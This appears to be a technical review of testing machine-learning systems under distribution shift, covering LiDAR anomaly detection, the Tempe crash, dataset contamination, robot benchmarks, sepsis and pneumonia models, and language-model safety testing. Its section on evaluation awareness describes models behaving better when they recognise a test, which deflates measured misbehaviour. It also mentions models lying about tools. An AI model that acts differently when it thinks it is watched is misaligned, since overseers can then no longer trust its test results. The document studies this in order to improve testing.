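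*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) introduces LIDO, which learns a typical set of features for each known class and flags points that fit none of them. It trains without any examples of unknown objects. LIDO beat every baseline on STU, but on 32-beam scans with inserted objects its average precision was only 7%, compared with 18% for the ensemble.

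*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called NDP. NDP creates examples of unknown objects by raising random patches of road into smooth bumps and labelling them as unknown. It also learns how the network's outputs usually look for each class and uses this to adjust the detection score. This addresses class imbalance, which otherwise makes scores unreliable for rare classes.

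Most of the gain came from the artificial bumps. On the validation set, average precision was 2% when the only unknowns in training were unlabelled leftovers such as rubbish bins. It rose to 59% with the bumps but no learned adjustment, and to 74% with the full method. In a related test, correcting the scores with fixed class frequencies instead lowered average precision from 57% to 24%. Like the bumps, the objects in STU stand on the road, so the method may do less well on unknown objects elsewhere.

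Li, Xiang and colleagues describe NDP's average precision as more than ten times the previous best. That is true against the original baselines, but NDP's score is only about four times LIDO's. Their comparison also leaves out the method from *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), an earlier paper by largely the same team.

The improvement is large, but mainly because NDP produced far fewer false alarms. It found no more objects than the largest logit did. The half-overlap rule is strict, and a car might brake for an object that the detector had only partly marked. But an FPR@95 of 3.3% is still high for such rare points. In a scan with 50 unknown points among 100,000, catching 95% of the unknown points would mean flagging about 48 points correctly and 3,300 wrongly.

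STU also leaves out bad weather. Its main results include only points within 50 metres, which a car at 45 miles per hour travels in 2.5 seconds.

### Night, rain and snow

DriveOSS, the dataset from Yan and colleagues, has 52 scenes recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy conditions and at night. Unknown objects appear in 33 of them, on routes that the training scenes do not include. When set to catch 95% of the unknown points, LIDO wrongly flagged 32.7% of the ordinary ones. This was the lowest false positive rate (FPR@95) of the detectors tested, but LIDO's average precision was only 4.4%. The detector with the highest average precision, 12.6%, had to flag every ordinary point to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Yan and colleagues did not test NDP, so its result on STU may not carry over to these conditions.

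Recognition of known classes also got worse, with LIDO's mean IoU falling from 58% on familiar types of scene to 41% on the scenes with unknown objects. Yan and colleagues then set a threshold that caught 95% of the unknown points in the validation data and relabelled every point that scored above it as unknown. This lowered LIDO's mean IoU for known classes to 23%, because the detector rejected many correct labels. LIDO's IoU for unknown objects was only 1%. A tester who measured recognition and detection separately would have missed the further drop in known-class IoU.

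Newer methods add other kinds of evidence. *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines class-based detection with a check on how well a model of normal scenes can reconstruct the data, and reports the best results so far on STU's validation set. *ReinSeg* (2026) uses camera images to refine LIDO's scores. Cameras may help, but they can also add weaknesses. In the DriveOSS tests, adding them raised one network's mean IoU from 35% to 48% on familiar types of scene but lowered it from 31% to 28% on scenes with unknown objects.

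### The Tempe crash

A car can hit an object that its software has already detected. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

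| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

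The changing labels look more like a data problem than anything else in the crash. A person pushing a bicycle shares features with two known classes and may be rare in training data. More examples might have made the label steadier, but we can't tell from the crash alone.

The software's design made the effect of the unstable label much worse. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the woman was moving across the road. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not predict by default that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of an object consistently labelled as a pedestrian.

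The lost history delayed the car's response. When the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits. It could therefore have avoided the crash if it had predicted the woman's path at that moment and braked immediately.

The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would have required harder braking than it allowed. Its designers had added a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms. After the delay, the software was not designed to brake hard if that would only make the collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

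Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

That left the operator as the main safeguard. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

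Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The hazard was therefore foreseeable, and a test of the whole system could have included it. Testers can replay recorded crossings, switch the labels at random, and check whether the software still predicts each person's path and brakes in time.

After the crash, Uber made three changes that don't depend on recognising a person pushing a bicycle. The software kept an object's history when its label changed, and it braked as hard as its limits allowed even when braking couldn't prevent a collision. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

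## General-purpose models: finding unfamiliar inputs when the training data are vast or secret

Nekrasov and colleagues could choose objects that were missing from the training scans because they had the scans. Someone testing a chatbot, or an image model trained on much of the web, can rarely do the same, because they don't know the training distribution and so can't tell whether an input lies outside it. The developer may keep the training data secret, and even a public collection of 400 million images is too large to look through.

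Published tests may also be in the training data, a form of leakage called contamination. And a task can be new only in how it combines familiar elements. For example, a model may have been trained on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs but no sketches of dogs, and there is no agreed rule for deciding whether a sketch of a dog is then out-of-distribution.

### Did CLIP do well because it had seen the test?

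Researchers treat ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, as OOD because ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. CLIP scores far better on it than ImageNet-trained models do, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, which contains many drawings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train an open version of CLIP. They found near duplicates of 3.1% of the test drawings, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised up to 69% of the drawings with duplicates but only 35% of those least like anything in the collection.

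Unusual drawings may simply be harder, so this comparison doesn't show that similar training images caused the success. To find out, Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the training data:

1. For each test drawing, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
2. Delete every web image that is more similar to the drawing than that one.
3. Train CLIP again from scratch and repeat the test.

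When researchers removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images, CLIP's accuracy on drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model that did equally well on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14%, so CLIP kept most of its advantage.

The result rules out close copies as the main explanation, but it doesn't show how CLIP would handle a style it had never seen, because many sketches remained in the training data. Removing them all would require a program that recognises every sketch, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether tattoos or small drawings on objects should count as sketches.

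Models can still fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled which combinations of concepts image models saw in training. In basic settings, accuracy dropped by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations. More data of the same kind did not fix this, but a greater variety of concepts helped. A tester should therefore try new combinations even when the training data clearly cover each concept.

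### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Web collections already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer shows whether a web-trained model can handle corruption absent from its training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions to replace those in ImageNet-C. They sorted 4,368 ImageNet photographs into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied each distortion at five strengths, which gave about 131,000 images.

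The table shows the accuracy of one large web-trained network before and after they trained it further on other images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts segments and colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
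| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The gains from retraining show that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify most of them. Much of the original drop in accuracy therefore occurred because the distortions were unfamiliar, although the retrained network may have learned shortcuts that work only on these distortions.

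Li, Klein and colleagues also cite the low scores as evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C. This is weak evidence, because they set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard model would do no better than chance. A better argument is that the image features of LAION-C were at a distance of about 70 from those of LAION's own pictures on a standard scale, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

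One study compared 58 vision models with 19 people who classified distorted images in a laboratory, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset. The best model clearly beat the best person on images distorted with stickers, shapes or a checkerboard. They were about equal on the other three distortions, though people did better on the strongest vertical lines. Models and people often failed on different images, so a tester can't judge which distortions are safe by looking at the images.

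LAION-C is public, so later web collections may include it. Li, Klein and colleagues ask developers not to train on it, but a tester who can't inspect the training data can't confirm that the developers complied. Distortions made privately for one test avoid this problem.

### Altered and freshly written problems for language models

Suppose a language model has memorised the answers to 20% of a public mathematics test and can solve 60% of the remaining problems. It scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. To get closer to its 60% success rate on problems it hasn't memorised, a tester can change the names and numbers in known problems, write new ones, or use problems published after the model's training data ended.

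A model may score lower on the new problems because they are harder, as the replacement ImageNet photographs were, so a lower score alone doesn't prove contamination. The tester can check by giving both sets to a model whose training ended before either set existed. If that model also does worse on the new problems, difficulty explains at least part of the gap. Dates are also unreliable evidence, because a new examination may reuse an old problem and a developer may update a model without announcing it.

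Small tests make the gap hard to detect. With 200 unrelated problems in each set, the difference between 68% and 60% has a standard error of 4.8 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Comparing each original problem with an altered version of it is more precise, because the two versions are usually about equally difficult.

Altered problems can also test whether a model is distracted by things that don't matter. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which irrelevant phrases or different symbols substantially lowered performance. Those studies tested older models, so their figures may not hold for a model released in late 2026.

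### Training small models on a known world

Researchers can also avoid the problem of secret training data by training a model from scratch on data they made themselves. Zhao and colleagues did this to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their tasks applied two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

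Models trained on some two-step combinations of operations got 100% of new strings right when the combination had appeared in training. Models trained on three of the four possible combinations got only 0.01% right on the fourth, which applies the second operation twice. Their intermediate steps were correct, and the errors were in the final answers.

Conversely, a model trained to apply the two operations in one order, then asked to use the other, gave correct answers with incorrect steps every time. The answers were correct because the order does not affect the result. A tester who checked only the answers would have missed the incorrect steps.

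Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Zhao and colleagues report 0% on tests that included an operation missing from the training data, but no learner could work out what an undefined symbol means. Their theory is also less informative than it looks. It limits the error on new data to

training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

where B is the largest possible loss and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the training and test distributions differ. If the test contains only new combinations, the two distributions don't overlap and Δ is 1. The limit is then at least twice the largest possible loss, so the theorem allows any result from perfect to completely wrong.

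In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reveal much about real reasoning models. Goedecke also objects that the task requires only fixed rules, with no need to abandon one approach and try another, and that the paper doesn't compare the models with people, who also struggle outside their field. In the revised paper, Zhao and colleagues partly answer the objection about size, but not the other two. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned existing ones with 8 and 14 billion, and saw similar trends.

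The experiments are good evidence that narrow training can produce fluent steps that fail on a new combination. They don't show that the far larger and more broadly trained models of late 2026 fail in the same way. Even in the small models, the failure was easy to repair once known. They learned the unseen combination quickly when it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning examples.

### Robots: changes before and during a task

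Tests that resemble the training data can also miss failures in robots. Many robot control programs, or policies, now score over 90% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks whose test conditions closely match those in training. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes policies that reached for a can of soup that was no longer there, or made nearly the same movements when given a meaningless instruction.

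The new benchmark adds 22 kinds of change before a task starts and 20 while the robot is working, such as moving the target, blocking the path or interrupting the camera. It tests 17 policies on eight tasks. The table shows average success rates for four of the policies.

| Policy | Usual conditions | Changed before the task | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
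| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |

FastWAM beat π0.5 under the usual conditions but did worse after either type of change. The timing of a change also mattered. LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time when the place to put the object had moved before the task began, and 29% when it moved during the task. When the camera changed instead, LingBot-VA succeeded 6% of the time if the change came beforehand and 61% if it came during the task, perhaps because the robot had by then done part of the task with a familiar view.

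Success rates fell most when two changes were combined. Five policies succeeded 70% to 88% of the time with one change and 87% to 99% with the other, but only 9% to 13% with both. If the two changes caused failures independently, success rates with both would be between 63% and 87%. However, all five policies scored close to one in eight on a set of eight tasks, so the combination may have made seven of the tasks practically impossible. A tester should first confirm that a person controlling the robot can still complete them.

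Training π0.5 on changed conditions helped it with new tasks. With ten demonstrations for each of eight training tasks, its average success across five kinds of change rose from 48% to 70%. Most of the gain came from blocked paths, where success rose from 20% to 96%. Success on the other four kinds rose by about nine percentage points on average, and success after camera changes was still only 21%.

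### When a model can recognise the test

Safety tests for language models often use prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, which may look unlike anything real users write. This difference is a covariate shift, with the added complication that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model gives forbidden help on 0.1% of prompts that look like tests and 1% of prompts that don't. If 80% of the test prompts look like tests, the measured rate is 0.28%. If only 10% of real prompts do, the rate in use is 0.91%, more than three times as high.

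In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to complete a task or measure performance. If four of five answers pointed to a test, the transcript scored 0.8. The AUROC of these scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major companies did better than its predecessors.

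Part of this ability may come from the mix of transcripts. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, while 44% of the real ones showed agents (models that use tools over many steps), mostly writing code. Labelling every chat a test and every agent session real would give an AUROC of 0.60.

The scores also depended on which model had written the replies in a real conversation. This explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and all the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use. A set of questions chosen for one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues chose questions separately for each model.

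Asking a model directly shows what it can recognise when prompted, if it answers honestly. It doesn't show whether the model would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that detecting a test, changing behaviour in response and being controllable can diverge substantially.

Researchers can train a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, without asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.7 for this method in all six models studied. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in four model families, how well the prompts can be separated is consistently related to model size. Such a classifier may be detecting only the prompts' style, though,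 so a tester should also compare the model's behavior on matched prompts that do and don't look like tests.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can test its successor on what people really ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they did this at OpenAI:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a user's message.
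2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then use another model to count each known kind.
4. After release, count again in real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The method was applied to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The new model showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in the replays as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

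For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Among kinds whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons. Predictions based on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were correct in 7 of 13.

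Simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall, because many rates barely changed. The replays were more accurate mainly where the rates did change, with smaller errors in 8 of 11 cases.

The largest error was in the forecast of how often the model would use web search as a calculator, which was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, such as how tools worked. When Williams and colleagues removed that source of error from the calculation, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

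The method uses private conversations, which limits what it can cover and who can check it. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying details automatically and published only totals. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attachments, so the forecasts may not apply to those uses. Because the same grader counted misbehaviour before and after release, both figures would omit anything it consistently missed.

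Outsiders can't normally get such data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to the chatbot. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations with each of five OpenAI models, which by the rule of three is enough to detect misbehaviour that occurs in at least 0.003% of replies.

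On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 3.6, and 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but too rough to show that a rate is below a strict limit. For six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools.

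### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Replays work best for misbehaviour that happens fairly often. OpenAI still considers targeted tests better for severe risks that are very rare. If a model passes a test of 1,000 prompts with no failures, its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 failures in 100,000 uses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that it refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Let p be the probability that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. The method forecasts the highest p among the n prompts expected in use:

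1. Draw a sample of prompts and estimate p for each, by generating many replies or by calculating the probability of one particular reply.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit the line ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. Set the share to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
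5. Convert the score back to a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper ends of distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share falls in a nearly straight line at high scores.

Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts have a p of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. The threshold for ln p then rises from −13.8 to −9.2, a third of the way to zero. If it keeps rising by a third of the remaining distance with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts will have a p of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7%.

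The total risk can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause a failure. If failures are independent and prompt i has probability pᵢ of causing one, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where the product runs over all the prompts. For 100,000 prompts that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, this probability is about 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make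 a model look safer than it is.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues generated replies repeatedly and checked them for useful content. Three times out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

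*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each prompt and uses extreme value theory to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be. For example, if one prompt in 50,000 is above a chosen danger level, a released model that receives 100,000 prompts has an 86% chance of receiving at least one of them.

All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues tested larger numbers of prompts, but not different kinds. People who want forbidden information change their methods when one fails, and they share the ones that work. If someone posts a new prompt that succeeds half the time, ten people who copy it have a 99.9% chance of at least one success, however low the forecast was. Recent real conversations make a better sample than invented prompts, but they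 can't include a trick that nobody has tried yet. Jones and colleagues therefore suggest that developers keep measuring the highest p after release, so that they can notice a rise before the model produces a harmful reply.

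## Final checks before release: outside sites, silent trials and written limits

Once a model is finished, its developer should freeze it, test it at sites that supplied none of its data, run it on live cases without showing anyone the results, and write down where people may use it. Hospitals provide the best-documented examples of what these checks can find and what happens without them.

### The Epic sepsis model

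Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

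Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested it at their own hospital. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that they examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With an alert at any score of 6 or higher, the results were:

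| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Recall was 33% and precision 12%. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients the model found, so staff would have had to respond to alerts on 38 patients for each one whose treatment the model might have sped up.

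Epic objected to the choice of threshold, although Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes that 6 was within the company's recommended range. A higher threshold would have caused fewer alerts but also lowered recall, which was already only a third. It could not have changed the AUROC.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objects that it relied on billing codes alone. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but not when it began, which matters most for an early warning.

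The model's inputs also had a timing problem, because they included antibiotic orders. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so a high score could just reflect that suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests.

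Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

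### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting when each system switched to it. They set each site's threshold to give a recall of 60%.

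| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Recall if excluded sepsis cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

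The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's own tests of the new version had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, so this time its figures were close to the outside results. In August 2025, however, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

A hospital can't copy another's threshold. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 would have found fewer than 60% of the cases. The highest AUROC also doesn't guarantee the highest precision. The model ranked patients better at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct at MetroHealth because sepsis was rarer there. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, with the same recall and specificity, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct.

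The last row of the table is calculated from the published exclusion rates. In a patient's first hour, the new version gives no reliable score without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available, and at Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the scores, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients the model will detect in time should include these excluded patients in the total.

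At the chosen thresholds, staff would still have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The study doesn't show whether the model saves lives.

Testing a model already in use is also harder because its alerts can affect the outcomes it is tested against. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert can prompt those orders and so help turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier ones, which makes a large effect unlikely.

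### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

The sepsis model's problems showed up as poor results at new hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) show how a model can also score very well for the wrong reason. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images showed signs of pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from both sources combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

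Much of the network's AUROC of 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. About 92% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other X-rays came from Mount Sinai. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for disease, therefore has an AUROC of about (1 + 0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

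Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but it could also identify the hospital from most individual parts of the image.

Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, keeping the number of images and the overall rate of disease the same:

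| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC on new X-rays from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The external score fell as the internal score rose. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gap in the last two rows is too large to be due to chance.

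The problem can also occur within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and a neural network distinguished their images without error. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). The researchers noticed the difference in machines only after they had looked through the images themselves.

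### From Asian records to Nigerian clinics

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a more recent study, published in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*. The researchers used public Asian datasets to develop a model that sorts pregnant women by health risk, using measurements such as blood pressure, heart rate and blood glucose. They tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria.

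| | Internal test | Nigerian records |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Recall at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

At the same specificity, the model missed 25.5% of high-risk women, up from 4.3%, and its predicted risks were off by an average of 23 percentage points, though its AUROC of 0.865 would look respectable by itself. Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was 0.581 and the false-alarm rate was 67%. Recalibration could correct the predicted risks, but it wouldn't improve how the model ranks women in that group.

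Yesil overstates this as misclassifying two-thirds of diabetic pregnant women. The false-alarm rate covers only women who were not at high risk, and many women in the top third may not have diabetes. The group also has only about 127 women, and the 95% interval for its AUROC is 0.43 to 0.73, so the model could be useless or moderately helpful for them.

The researchers removed 1,987 duplicate records before their analysis, so duplicates probably don't explain the high internal score. Duplicates may have inflated other results in this field through leakage. *Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh using machine learning* found 562 repeated readings in a dataset of 1,014 records.

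### What a pass at one outside hospital establishes

In one experiment, Zech and colleagues trained their network only on NIH images. Its AUROC was 0.750 at NIH, 0.725 in Indiana and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The difference between NIH and Indiana was well within chance, so the network would have passed a test done only in Indiana, despite the clear drop at Mount Sinai. Indiana's X-rays all came from outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department.

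Statistics can give an idea of how much the next site might differ. If a model has been tested at k sites, and the results have mean m and standard deviation s, a 95% prediction interval for one more site is:

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the new sepsis model's four AUROCs, the prediction interval for a fifth health system runs from 0.62 to 0.97, calculated on the log-odds scale so that it can't exceed 1. Sampling error within each of the four systems was only about 0.01. Almost all of the interval's width comes from differences between hospitals, so more patients at the same hospitals would hardly narrow it. With one outside site, s can't be calculated.

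The formula assumes the sites are a random sample of the places where the model will be used, but they rarely are. Developers tend to test at large teaching hospitals that have spare staff and plenty of data.

Zech and colleagues recommend testing on data from a varied collection of hospitals, since any one hospital may share a misleading cue with the training data. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers programs that analyse images of the eye, lists LumineticsCore as validated in multiple countries and settings, but found only single-country validation for AEYE-DS and none for OphtAI.

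Wong and colleagues, by contrast, want each health system to validate the model locally before using it. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety as a major gap in current practice. Only local tests can show that the right threshold is 14 instead of 37, or that blood counts arrive too late.

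The prediction interval suggests that neither kind of test can replace the other. Even with 20 sites and the same spread of results, it would run from 0.74 to 0.95. Broad validation shows how widely performance varies, but a hospital needs its own data to find out where it falls in that range. The developer should validate the model broadly before selling it, and the buyer should test it on local data before switching it on. A hospital with too few cases to measure recall can use the range from the broad study and check its own false-alarm rate, prevalence and image formats.

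### Silent trials

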